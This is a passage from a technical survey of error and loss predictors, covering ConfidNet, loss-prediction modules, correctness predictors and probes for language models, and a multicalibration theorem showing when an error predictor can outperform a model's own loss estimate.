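In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested exploration rewards on a grid of 900 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. The picture was fixed in half of the cells and random on every visit in the other half. A program moved around the grid for 35,000 steps while a world model learned to predict the pictures. When the reward was the raw prediction error, the program spent nearly all its time among the random cells. The world model's final error on the fixed pictures was 7.11, about the same as guessing 0.5 for every pixel. When the program moved at random, the error was 2.35.

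Bhaskara and Wang's remedy is a second network, the critic, which predicts the error that remains just after the world model has trained on a cell. The reward is the current error minus this prediction. On random cells the two soon match, so the reward disappears. Averaged over five runs in a very simple world, the final error fell to 1.86, close to the 1.74 that the program reached when it was given the true noise level.

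The critic in effect learns DEUP's noise estimate a(x), while the current error is observed directly. But Bhaskara and Wang note that the critic's estimate also includes any error the world model cannot reduce, much as a learned noise level does. This is reasonable for exploration, since more visits would not reduce that error, but it makes the reward useless as a warning that the model is wrong.

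## Loss heads, meta-models and correctness predictors for language models

DEUP needs nothing from the main predictor except its predictions. Several other designs use features from the main network's hidden layers, which are more informative than raw pixels or words. These designs also differ from DEUP in what they learn to output, and most do not use held-out data.

### Ranking losses instead of predicting them

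Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, attached a small "loss prediction module" to an image network. The module takes the outputs of several hidden layers, condenses each into a short list of numbers, and combines the lists to predict a single loss. It trains with the main network on the same labelled images. People then label the images with the highest predicted losses, both parts are retrained, and the process repeats.

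Their first attempt trained the module on squared error, as DEUP does, and it chose worse images than existing methods. They explain that the main network's losses shrink throughout training, so the module mostly learned to follow the overall level. Their solution was to compare images in pairs. If the main network's loss is higher on image i than on image j, and the module predicts gᵢ and gⱼ, the module's penalty is

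max( 0, 1 − (gᵢ − gⱼ) )

If the module predicts 0.5 for the harder image and 0.2 for the other, the penalty is 0.7. It falls to zero once the harder image's prediction is at least 1 higher than the other. Adding 10 to both predictions doesn't change the penalty, so the module learns to rank images but does not learn a scale for its scores. A ranking is enough for choosing which images to label, but subtracting a noise estimate from such a score would be meaningless, so the module cannot estimate excess risk.

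Yoo and Kweon tested the module on three tasks, starting from 1,000 labelled images and adding 1,000 per round. The table gives the main network's score out of 100 after the last round. Entropy sampling picks the images on which the network's output is least certain, and core-set sampling picks a varied set. The last column is the share of pairs of test images that the module ordered correctly; guessing would give 50%.

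| Task | Random | Entropy | Core-set | Loss module | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying small photographs | 87.6 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 91.0 | 91% |
| Finding objects in photographs | 71.2 | 72.2 | 71.7 | 73.4 | about 70% |
| Locating body joints | 78.6 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 80.5 | about 75% |

In classification, the module improved on entropy by only 0.4 points. It gained more on the other two tasks, where a network's output has no natural measure of confidence. For body joints, the predicted loss correlated with the real loss at 0.68, compared with 0.45 for an entropy score adapted to the task.

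### Predicting the probability of the true class

A classifier's highest class probability is the usual measure of its confidence, but it tends to be high for wrong answers too. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, preferred the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. If this is above 1/2, no other class can have a higher probability, so the classifier must be right. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher probability, so the classifier must be wrong. Between these limits the classifier can be right or wrong, although they found little overlap between the two cases in practice.

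ConfidNet is a second network trained to predict the probability that a classifier assigns to an image's true class, which is unknown for new images. It takes the classifier's last hidden layer as input, passes it through five further layers, and is trained to minimise squared error on the classifier's training images. The classifier stays fixed. In a later step, ConfidNet gets its own copy of the classifier's earlier layers, which are then trained further.

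The probability of the true class is the exponential of minus the log loss, so ConfidNet is a loss predictor in different units. The change of units matters when outcomes are random. If p is the true distribution at x and q the classifier's prediction, the value that minimises ConfidNet's squared error is

Σ p(y) q(y)

For a fair coin, the ConfidNet score is 0.5 whatever the classifier predicts. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 for heads therefore get the same score, though their expected log losses are 1.204 and 0.693. The score is the correct probability that the predicted side comes up, which is what ConfidNet is meant to estimate, but one cannot tell from it that the forecast of 0.9 was overconfident.

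Corbière and colleagues report that ConfidNet detected errors better than the classifier's highest probability and the other methods they tried, with the clearest gains on small networks and simple images. They also tried training on labels of "right" and "wrong", but few of these labels are "wrong" because an accurate classifier makes few mistakes on its training images. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), which also describes ConfidNet, suggests that the true-class probability works better than these labels because it distinguishes narrowly correct predictions from comfortably correct ones.

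### A second model on a frozen network

Companies often have a trained network that they can't afford to retrain, or that they have tuned for other purposes such as privacy. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning Using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (Shen, Bu and colleagues, 2023) adds a small model to such a network without changing it. This meta-model takes several of the network's hidden layers as input because unfamiliar images may look ordinary at one level of detail and odd at another.

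The meta-model is a second-order predictor that outputs a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities. This distribution has one positive parameter αᵧ for each class y. The predicted probability of a class is its αᵧ divided by the total α₀, and a larger total means more certainty about these probabilities. With two classes, the values (1, 1) and (10, 10) both give each class a probability of 0.5, but (10, 10) indicates more certainty.

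Despite the name, the meta-model does not learn from the main network's errors. It learns to predict the labels again from the main network's features, using the same training set, and in the test of detecting mistakes, the mistakes are the meta-model's own. Its training objective is the kind of penalised loss that Bengs and colleagues criticised. With a penalty of weight λ, the earlier calculation for coin tosses extends to K classes, where the best values are

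αᵧ = 1 + p(y)/λ, so that α₀ = K + 1/λ

The total is the same at every input, so a meta-model that minimised its objective perfectly would assign the same certainty to every image. Useful differences in α₀ can come only from the meta-model's limited flexibility, early stopping, or how it extrapolates.

Shen and colleagues stop training early, but not when validation loss is lowest. To detect unfamiliar images, they add noise to some validation images, treat the noisy copies as unfamiliar, and stop when the uncertainty estimate best separates them from the originals. This needs no new data, but the result depends on how well the noise imitates the unfamiliar images the network will receive.

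| Design | Reads | Learns to output | Learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEUP | the input, or features such as density and variance | expected loss | held-out losses |
| Yoo and Kweon | several hidden layers | a score that ranks losses | losses on the training set |
| ConfidNet | the last hidden layer, then its own copy of the earlier ones | probability of the true class | the training set |
| Dirichlet meta-model | several hidden layers | distribution over class probabilities | labels of the training set |

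### How much training losses can teach

Lahlou and colleagues object that loss prediction modules learn only the error on training data, while choosing new data requires estimates of the error on inputs outside the training set. ConfidNet has the same weakness. If the classifier has memorised its training images, ConfidNet could score perfectly on them by always returning 1.

The objection is right about the size of the errors, but a module trained only on training losses can still rank them. Yoo and Kweon's module put 91% of pairs of new photographs in the right order. A likely reason is that the training images a network finds hardest to fit resemble the new images it gets wrong. Random cropping and flipping also mean that the network rarely sees the same training image twice. Training losses may therefore be good enough for choosing what to label, but they are a poor basis for estimating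 how often a prediction will fail. Lahlou and colleagues did not include a loss prediction module in their image and drug comparisons, so it is unclear how much held-out losses would have helped.

These architectures don't require training losses. Shen and colleagues describe earlier meta-models that learned from held-out examples whether the main network was right, and they object mainly to the need for extra data. Researchers who predict the errors of language models can obtain held-out labels fairly easily by giving the model questions with known answers.

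### Will this answer be correct?

For a language model, the outcome to predict is usually whether an answer is right. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the point-wise risk is the probability of a wrong answer. An error predictor can estimate this probability from the question alone, to help decide whether to send the question to a stronger model, or from the question and answer together, to help decide whether to show the answer. Kang and colleagues similarly distinguish uncertainty about a query from uncertainty about a query-answer pair.

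The labels come from comparing answers with a reference, either by approximate text matching or by having another language model judge them. Both methods can introduce errors. Text matching, for example, counts a sensible request for clarification as a wrong answer.

The simplest method is to ask the model whether an answer is correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) made this approach well known. It measures a model's confidence with P(True), the probability the model gives to the word "True" when shown a question and a proposed answer. A related measure, P(IK), for "I know", estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly.

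Developers can also train a model to state its confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward that depends on the stated confidence p:

2p − p² for a correct answer, −p² for a wrong one

If the true chance of being correct is c, the expected reward for stating confidence p is 2cp − p². This is highest at p = c, where it equals c², so answering more accurately still raises the reward. After training, the expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049. This measure groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. Accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

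A low calibration error alone would prove little, because a confidence of 0.358 for every answer would give a calibration error of zero. But it would also give an average squared error of 0.230, compared with 0.166 for the trained model, so the trained model's stated confidence does help to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Guo and colleagues trained a second version of the model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. A small classifier then used the model's internal activations near the marker to decide whether to look up more information. This system triggered a lookup for 88% of the wrong answers, compared with 15% when they applied the same procedure to the original model.

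### Reading a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the model's answer is correct. It takes very little compute to run, leaves the model unchanged, and can be very accurate on a narrow task. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), a logistic regression probe trained on 2,000 arithmetic problems written in digits predicted whether the model would be correct before it began its answer, with a cross-validated AUROC of 0.93.

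Predicting from the question whether a model will succeed is harder when the model reasons at length first. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on activations from before the model began its answer. At high reasoning effort, the probes predicted the model's success rate less accurately, and nonlinear probes lost more accuracy than linear ones. This makes sense, because the result then depends partly on reasoning the model has not yet done.

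Activations may also add little to what a good reader could get from the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on the first 48 tokens (words or parts of words) of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758 on 412 answers, 45 of them wrong. A language model fine-tuned to read the visible text did better, but the activations still helped to tell apart two answers to the same question.

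### One error predictor for many language models

The remaining option is to train a separate language model on records of past answers to predict whether an answer is correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Xiao, Patil and colleagues tested whether the predictor has to be the model that gave the answers.

Their main data come from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects. They had each language model write out its answers in full, and a judge model compared these with the correct choices. They used about 10,000 questions per model for training and about 3,500 others for testing. The error predictor takes the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote it, and returns the probability that the answer is correct.

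To look for self-knowledge, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict both their own correctness and each other's. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's wider knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%. When the predictors saw only the questions, neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. For example, Llama's predictions of its own correctness were right on 77.6% of questions, and Qwen's predictions of Llama's correctness were right on 78.2%.

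This last comparison is weaker than it looks, because Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly and a program that always predicted success would be about as accurate. Accuracy is too crude a measure to reveal a small advantage. The comparison with visible answers is more convincing, because a model with useful internal information should have predicted the correctness of its own answers better than an outside predictor did.

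Xiao and colleagues then trained one predictor, the Generalized Correctness Model (GCM), on the records of eight models. The GCM is a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. The eight models have 3 to 72 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The table compares the GCM with predictors of the same size, each trained on a single model's record. The GCM was not trained on records from the last two models in the table.

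| Model whose answers are judged | AUROC, single-model predictor | AUROC, GCM | Calibration error, single-model predictor | Calibration error, GCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| Phi-3-mini (new to the GCM) | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B (new to the GCM) | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.022 | 0.029 |

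The Qwen3-8B row directly tests self-knowledge, because its single-model predictor is Qwen3-8B trained on its own record. The GCM still outperformed it. On average across all eight models, the GCM's accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher than the single-model predictors', and its AUROC was 0.041 higher. The GCM was trained on eight times as many records as any single-model predictor, so some of the gain may come from the amount of data rather than its variety.

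Asking the model itself did much worse than the GCM in some cases. Llama3-70B's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.584, against 0.849 for the much smaller GCM. For Phi-3-mini, the figures were 0.643 and 0.876. Qwen3-32B's untrained confidence was the best of the self-estimates, with an AUROC of 0.861, and the GCM improved on it by only 0.016.

The GCM also helped decide when Llama3-70B should decline to answer. With errors limited to 5% of the answers given, it allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama's own confidence and 10.8% more than a predictor trained only on Llama's record. For translating questions into database queries, a GCM raised the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.891 for one model and from 0.901 to 0.929 for another.

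When Xiao and colleagues gave the predictors the chosen option as well as the question, the GCM's accuracy rose by 7 percentage points and the single-model predictor's by 4. Adding the full wording of the answer improved both further. Removing the answering model's name lowered the GCM's AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, though its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%. The GCM's skill therefore comes largely from checking answers against its own knowledge, and less from patterns specific to each answering model. This is a limitation when both models have learned the same mistake.

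A developer who cannot train a predictor can put past cases in the prompt. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the five most similar records of Gemma3-27B's past answers before asking it to judge a new answer. Its accuracy rose from 80.7% to 83.3%, and its calibration error fell from 0.166 to 0.119. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not improve when given such records.

### Looking for inside knowledge

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected that comparing probes on a model's own activations with probes on another model's hides a real advantage for the former, because two models often succeed and fail on the same questions. The models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe on one model's activations can therefore predict the other's success just by detecting whether its own model will succeed.

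One study trained probes on activations from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, recorded while each model read a question. Some probes predicted whether that same model would answer correctly, and others predicted whether a different model would. On the full test sets, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's. Gemma-2-9B's own activations did have an advantage on factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' success. This suggests that the advantage came from better features rather than self-knowledge.

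The next analysis used only questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success better than the outside probe did in all nine comparisons. The gain was about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. In a later comparison that included Qwen-3-32B, the differences in AUROC, averaged over layers, ranged from zero to 0.034. A model's own activations gave no advantage on mathematics questions.

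The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones. Ashuach and colleagues take this as a sign that the advantage reflects whether the model has recalled a particular fact. In mathematics, success may depend more on the problem itself, which is available to any model.

This is reasonable evidence that a little inside knowledge exists, but the selected questions exaggerate its value. The two models disagree on these questions, so any sign in the other model's activations that it will answer correctly misleads the outside probe. In practice nobody knows in advance where two models will disagree, and over all questions the advantage was close to zero. The finding is therefore consistent with that of Xiao and colleagues. A developer who wants to predict errors can choose the best available predictor, even if it is not the model that gave the answers.

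Research on predicting other kinds of behaviour is divided. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their own past behaviour and predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the actual frequencies, compared with 0.28 for another model given the same records. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour in other cases more than an explanation by a different model that gave the same answer. Neither result concerns correctness, and a model could have some insight into its habits without being able to tell when it is wrong.

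### Small models that imitate the large one

Outside models can also estimate a large language model's uncertainty without predicting its errors. Many systems speed up a large model by having a small "draft" model propose the next few words, which the large model then checks. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses several of these draft models to estimate the large model's uncertainty.

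Let qₖ be the prediction of draft k for the next token, and q̄ the average over the drafts. Let t be the large model's prediction, averaged over plausible versions of its weights. The estimate is the average divergence of the drafts from t, which splits exactly into two parts:

average of D(qₖ ‖ t) = average of D(qₖ ‖ q̄) + D(q̄ ‖ t)

Park and colleagues call the first part of the right-hand side a variance and the second a bias. This bias measures how badly the drafts imitate the large model, because t is the large model's average prediction, not the true distribution. It does not include the large model's systematic errors.

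Suppose the large model gives a probability of 0.9 to one of two possible answers, and two drafts give it 0.8 and 0.6. The variance part is 0.024 and the bias part is 0.154, whether or not that answer is correct. If both drafts also gave 0.9, both parts would be zero. Training the drafts to imitate the large model makes such agreement more likely, including where the large model is wrong.

The reference value in the main experiment has the same limitation. The experiment added random noise to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to produce three variants, and treated the disagreement among them as the true epistemic uncertainty. Training 3-billion-parameter draft models on separate portions of the large model's answers reduced the estimation error from 0.327 to 0.204. This shows that small models can, with little compute, reproduce the disagreement among noisy copies of a large one. The experiment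 doesn't test whether that disagreement reveals errors the copies share.

Only the second experiment, on school mathematics problems, involves actual errors. Park and colleagues used held-out answers to fit a logistic regression that converts the uncertainty estimate into a probability of being correct. This regression is an error predictor with one input, much like the version of DEUP whose only input is a Gaussian process's variance. Its AUROC was 0.784 with the trained drafts and 0.785 with untrained ones, so the training that made the uncertainty estimate more faithful did not improve the detection of wrong answers. The training did reduce the calibration error from 0.076 to 0.058.

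The noisy copies gave an AUROC of 0.782. It is unclear whether the 3-billion-parameter drafts save computation, since the paper lists their computation relative to the noisy copies as 0.75 in one table and 1.08 in another. The 1-billion-parameter drafts used 0.58 times as much computation as the noisy copies and gave an AUROC of 0.778.

### New subjects and new models

An error predictor learns from questions with known answers, but people need it for other questions. Xiao and colleagues tested how well a GCM trained on MMLU works on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions without answer options.

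| Predictor | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 82.7% | 0.155 | 0.839 |
| Single-model predictor trained on TriviaQA | 84.4% | 0.023 | 0.895 |
| GCM trained on MMLU | 82.8% | 0.105 | 0.896 |
| The same GCM, recalibrated on 5% of TriviaQA | 84.4% | 0.031 | 0.896 |

The GCM ranked the answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia questions, but its probabilities were wrong by about 10 percentage points on average. A few hundred labelled answers from the new collection were enough to correct most of this error. Anyone who relies on the probabilities themselves, for example to keep errors below 5%, therefore needs some labelled data from the new subject. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the predictor carried over better to new models than to new questions.

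Probes have a poorer record. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which probes trained on one collection of questions did much worse on others. One possible reason is that probes pick up accidental clues, such as answer length, that indicate correctness in one collection but not in another.

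They designed a training set that removes such clues. They added either "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to detect whether that word was right. Correct and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer's length nor the added word alone predicts the label. The probe has to combine the word with whatever the activations indicate about correctness.

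They trained probes on TriviaQA for three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and tested them on HaluEval and PopQA without further training. The table gives the AUROC for ordinary probes, trained directly on right and wrong answers, and for the balanced ones.

| Model | TriviaQA, ordinary | TriviaQA, balanced | HaluEval, ordinary | HaluEval, balanced | PopQA, ordinary | PopQA, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
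| Gemma-2-2b | 0.769 | 0.759 | 0.654 | 0.745 | 0.541 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.752 | 0.687 | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.615 | 0.732 | 0.607 | 0.678 | 0.585 | 0.573 |

For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probes did better than the balanced probes on TriviaQA and worse on both new collections, as expected if they relied on accidental clues. The balanced probes did better in five of the six transfer tests. But the two kinds of probe read the activations at different positions in the text, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

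Both nearly failed in the remaining case, Qwen on PopQA. The balanced probe scored 0.573, while a much simpler probe, which only compares the average activations of the two groups, scored 0.672 despite being nearly useless on TriviaQA. The labels may partly explain these results. PopQA's questions are about obscure people and things, and the models often asked for clarification, which the text matching marked as wrong.

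Another experiment shows that a probe can do well on the collection it was trained on and still fail elsewhere. Bhandari and colleagues compressed Gemma's 2,304 activation values to the directions in which the TriviaQA data varied most, then retrained the probe. With 256 directions, performance was almost unchanged on all three collections. With 16, the probe still scored 0.688 on TriviaQA and 0.683 on HaluEval but no longer did significantly better than chance on PopQA. The information it needed for PopQA's obscure subjects lay in directions that barely mattered on its training data.

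Even the successful transfers are modest, with AUROCs of at most 0.745. These scores are not directly comparable with the GCM's, because Bhandari and colleagues kept at most one right and one wrong answer per question, which prevents a probe from scoring well merely by recognising hard questions. The shift between collections was also fairly mild, since all three consist of short factual questions.

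There is even less evidence on newer models. Of the two models that were new to the GCM, Phi-3-mini is older than most of those it trained on, and Qwen3-32B was released alongside one of them, so neither result shows what happens when a developer replaces a model with a later, stronger one. All the answering models in these two studies date from 2024 or 2025 and have at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

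## When an error predictor can know more than the model

A classifier that outputs probabilities already provides an estimate of its own loss. If it forecasts a 0.7 chance of rain and that probability is correct, the squared loss will be 0.09 on the 70% of days when it rains and 0.49 on the other 30%, which averages 0.21. An error predictor is useful only if it can estimate the loss more accurately than the classifier's own probabilities do.

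Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) proved in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that, for outcomes with two values, an error predictor can beat the model's built-in estimate only if the model's probabilities are wrong. They also proved that the error predictor's output then shows where those probabilities are wrong. This strengthens an objection to DEUP and similar methods, which is that anyone who can predict a model's errors should correct the model instead.

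### The loss estimate inside a forecast

Write p for the probability that the model gives to a positive outcome. If positive outcomes really occurred with probability p, the expected loss would be

H(p) = p × loss(1, p) + (1 − p) × loss(0, p)

Gollakota and colleagues call this the self-entropy estimate. For squared loss it is p(1 − p), and for log loss it is the entropy of the forecast. The estimate is only as good as the forecast. The earlier forecast gave a fair coin a 0.9 probability of heads, so its estimate under log loss is 0.325, far below the expected loss of 1.204.

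The advantage of an error predictor e is the amount by which it improves on this estimate, measured in squared error:

advantage = E[ (loss − H(p))² ] − E[ (loss − e)² ]

An error predictor that always returns H(p) has an advantage of zero, and a poor one has a negative advantage. The maximum advantage depends partly on what information the error predictor receives.

| Access | Example | Fault in the model that it can expose |
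|---|---|---|
| The prediction only | the self-entropy estimate | forecasts of a given value are wrong on average |
| The prediction and the inputs | the basic DEUP algorithm | forecasts are wrong in a group that the inputs can pick out |
| Also the model's hidden layers | loss heads, probes | forecasts are wrong in a group that the hidden layers can pick out |
| Also outside information | a hospital that has the patient's history as well as the scan | forecasts are wrong in a group that only the outside information can pick out |

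Access to the model's hidden layers matters more when the error predictor is much smaller than the model, because a powerful error predictor could recompute those layers from the inputs.

### One forecast for two groups

Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for everyone, but the population has two equally large groups, with true rates of 0.9 and 0.5. If the model class contains only constant predictions, 0.7 is the best one, and with enough data a posterior or an ensemble would settle on it with near certainty.

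| Group | True rate | Self-entropy estimate | Expected squared loss | Loss after correcting the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The self-entropy estimate is right on average but wrong by 0.08 in each group. An error predictor that can tell the groups apart would return 0.13 and 0.29, so its advantage in squared error is 0.08², or 0.0064. An error predictor that receives only the model's prediction gets 0.7 in every case, so its best estimate is 0.21 for both groups.

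The same group information could correct the model. Forecasting 0.9 for one group and 0.5 for the other lowers the average loss from 0.21 to 0.17. The self-entropy estimates, 0.09 and 0.25, are then exactly right in both groups, so the error predictor would add nothing.

The forecast differs from the true rate by 0.2 in both groups, so the excess risk is 0.04 in both, and the second group's loss is higher only because its outcomes are noisier.

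An ordinary calibration check would not find this problem, because a model that always predicts the average outcome is perfectly calibrated, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out. Similar cases occur in practice. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) examined two recalibrated chest X-ray classifiers with no detectable overall error and found sets of similar patients in which their errors ran in opposite directions. The audit found these sets with a forest of decision trees trained on the outcomes, so it did not need an error predictor either.

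### Why an advantage exposes a fault

Multicalibration is the stronger requirement that a model be calibrated within many groups at once. To state it precisely, let a test c give each case a weight between −1 and 1, which may depend on the prediction and on whatever other information is available. The model's violation on that test is the size of

E[ c (y − p) ]

and its multicalibration error is the largest violation over a chosen family of tests. In the example, a test that gives the first group a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1 finds a violation of 0.2.

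The main theorem of Gollakota and colleagues links this error to the advantage. It covers proper losses with values between 0 and 1. Take any family of error predictors, and turn each member e into the test

c = H′(p) (e − H(p))

where H′(p) is the slope of H, which equals loss(1, p) − loss(0, p). Then

½ × largest advantage ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage in a slightly wider family)

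The wider family also contains weighted averages of each error predictor and the self-entropy estimate.

The left half says that an advantage of α implies a violation of at least α/2. The proof is short:

1. The outcome y is 0 or 1, so the loss has only two possible values at a given p, and we can write it as H(p) + (y − p) H′(p). Let r = (y − p) H′(p) be the part that the self-entropy estimate misses.
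2. Let g = e − H(p) be the difference between the two loss estimates. The advantage is then α = E[r²] − E[(r − g)²] = 2E[rg] − E[g²].
3. Since E[g²] cannot be negative, E[rg] is at least α/2.
4. But rg = (y − p) H′(p) g, which is (y − p) times the test c. The violation on this test is therefore at least α/2.

For squared loss in the two-group example, H′(0.7) is −0.4, so the test gives the groups weights of 0.032 and −0.032. The violation is 0.0064, twice the guaranteed minimum.

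The right half follows from adjusting the loss estimate slightly. If the test c has a violation of β, adding βg to H(p), with the sign chosen to match, gives an advantage of at least β². Because of the square, an advantage of 0.0001 is compatible with a violation of 0.01, so a small advantage rules out large violations but not moderate ones.

Step 1 also explains why the result is so strong. At a fixed p, predicting which of two losses will occur is the same task as predicting the outcome. We can even convert a predicted loss back into a probability:

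corrected forecast = p + (e − H(p)) / H′(p)

This gives 0.7 + (0.13 − 0.21)/(−0.4) = 0.9 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. If the error predictor is accurate, this calculation turns it into a better classifier than the model.

### Where the loss reveals nothing

The correction fails when H′(p) is zero, because the two possible losses are then equal. Under squared loss this happens at p = 0.5, where the loss is 0.25 whatever the outcome. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for everyone and the two groups have true rates of 0.9 and 0.1. The model is badly wrong, since correct forecasts would lower its loss from 0.25 to 0.09. But its self-entropy estimate exactly matches its loss for every person, so no error predictor can estimate that loss better.

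Log loss has the same blind spot, which is why the loss was identical in both worlds of the earlier X-ray example.

An error predictor trained on squared losses can detect errors near the blind spot, but it is much better at detecting errors in confident forecasts. Under squared loss, a forecast p that is off by d contributes (1 − 2p)² d² to the largest possible advantage. An error of 0.1 contributes 0.0064 at p = 0.9 and only 0.0004 at p = 0.6.

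Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses with different blind spots. For example, adding 0.2 to the squared loss whenever the outcome is positive does not change which forecast is best, but it moves the blind spot from 0.5 to 0.6. The model that always predicts 0.5 then has a self-entropy estimate of 0.35, while its expected losses in the two groups are 0.43 and 0.27. Scoring each answer as right or wrong also avoids the problem, because right and wrong answers always have different losses. If the model answers "yes" whenever it predicts 0.5, it is wrong for 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, and an error predictor can learn this difference.

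### How large the advantage is in practice

Gollakota and colleagues tested the theory on two tabular datasets, with six kinds of base model and four kinds of error predictor, which received the inputs and the base model's prediction. The error predictors' advantage grew with the base model's multicalibration error and was larger in subgroups where the base model was less well calibrated. The advantage was negligible for well-calibrated base models.

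The last result is probably due in part to the kind of data. The experiments followed the design of *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024), which reports more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms on tables, images and text. On tables, the algorithms did not improve the calibration of simple neural networks for the worst-calibrated group. They helped more with large image and language models, so a negligible advantage on two tables is weak evidence about those models.

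Whether an error predictor's advantage is negligible also depends on which predictor is used. Hansen and colleagues note that for nearly any imperfect model, the cases it gets wrong form a group that exposes a violation. Finding that group may require a predictor as complex as the model. If four kinds of error predictor find nothing, the model may still have errors that a better one, or one with more information, would find.

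Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ran a similar test on images. They trained an 18-layer network on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to train a small error predictor, which took the network's last hidden layer as input and predicted whether the network's answer would be wrong. They compared it with a baseline of one minus the network's highest class probability. The error predictor gained almost nothing over this baseline on CIFAR-10 as training went on, but it gained clearly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on a collection of car models. It gained least when the main predictor was an ensemble of five networks, which suggests that averaging several networks already removes much of what an error predictor could correct.

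However, they plotted only the change in advantage since the first round of training. A flat line shows that the advantage did not grow, but there may have been one from the start.

They also concluded that if no error predictor has an advantage above α, a program that answers only the cases in which the model is most confident loses at most √(2α) in accuracy by using the model's own confidence to order cases, however few it answers. This bound is too strong. Suppose a model is completely confident on 1% of cases and always wrong there, while on the rest it has a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. The largest possible advantage is 0.01, so the bound is 0.14. But a program that answers only the most confident 1% gets every answer wrong, whereas it could have got 90% right by answering a different 1%. The bound √(2α/c) does hold, where c is the share of cases answered. A small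 advantage therefore gives little assurance to someone who acts on only a few very confident predictions.

### Should one fix the model instead?

The objection is right in the straight-line example. The best line's signed error, x² − 1/3, is a simpler curve than the squared error that DEUP would learn. Adding the signed error to the line gives the parabola.

The theorem makes the objection general for forecasts of two-valued outcomes. Any advantage yields a test with a violation β, and moving the forecasts along that test lowers their squared loss by at least β². *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes the original multicalibration algorithm as repeatedly finding such a violation and patching it. According to *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), the procedure can start from any model and only lowers its squared loss, but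 it produces a more complex model.

One corrected model can also serve many losses, whereas an error predictor learns only one, so a user with a different loss has to train another. Gollakota and colleagues show that a single suitably multicalibrated model can have self-entropy estimates that nearly match the best error predictor in a given class, for every proper loss that does not change too sharply with the forecast.

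The theorem implies that if a loss head on a classifier still has a clear advantage when training ends, the classifier has a correctable fault. The head may nevertheless be useful during training, when it can show where the forecasts are wrong.

**The model is frozen.** Owners who cannot change a model or afford to retrain it can still correct its forecasts, which weakens one defence of error predictors. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that adjusts a base model's output without changing the model. The system trains a set of decision trees on the input features and the base model's forecast, adds their correction, and repeats with the corrected forecast as an input. It stops when the loss on separate validation data no longer falls, and it keeps the original forecast if the first round does not help. The system improved log loss for 88.7% of the more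 than 120 Meta models it was tested on.

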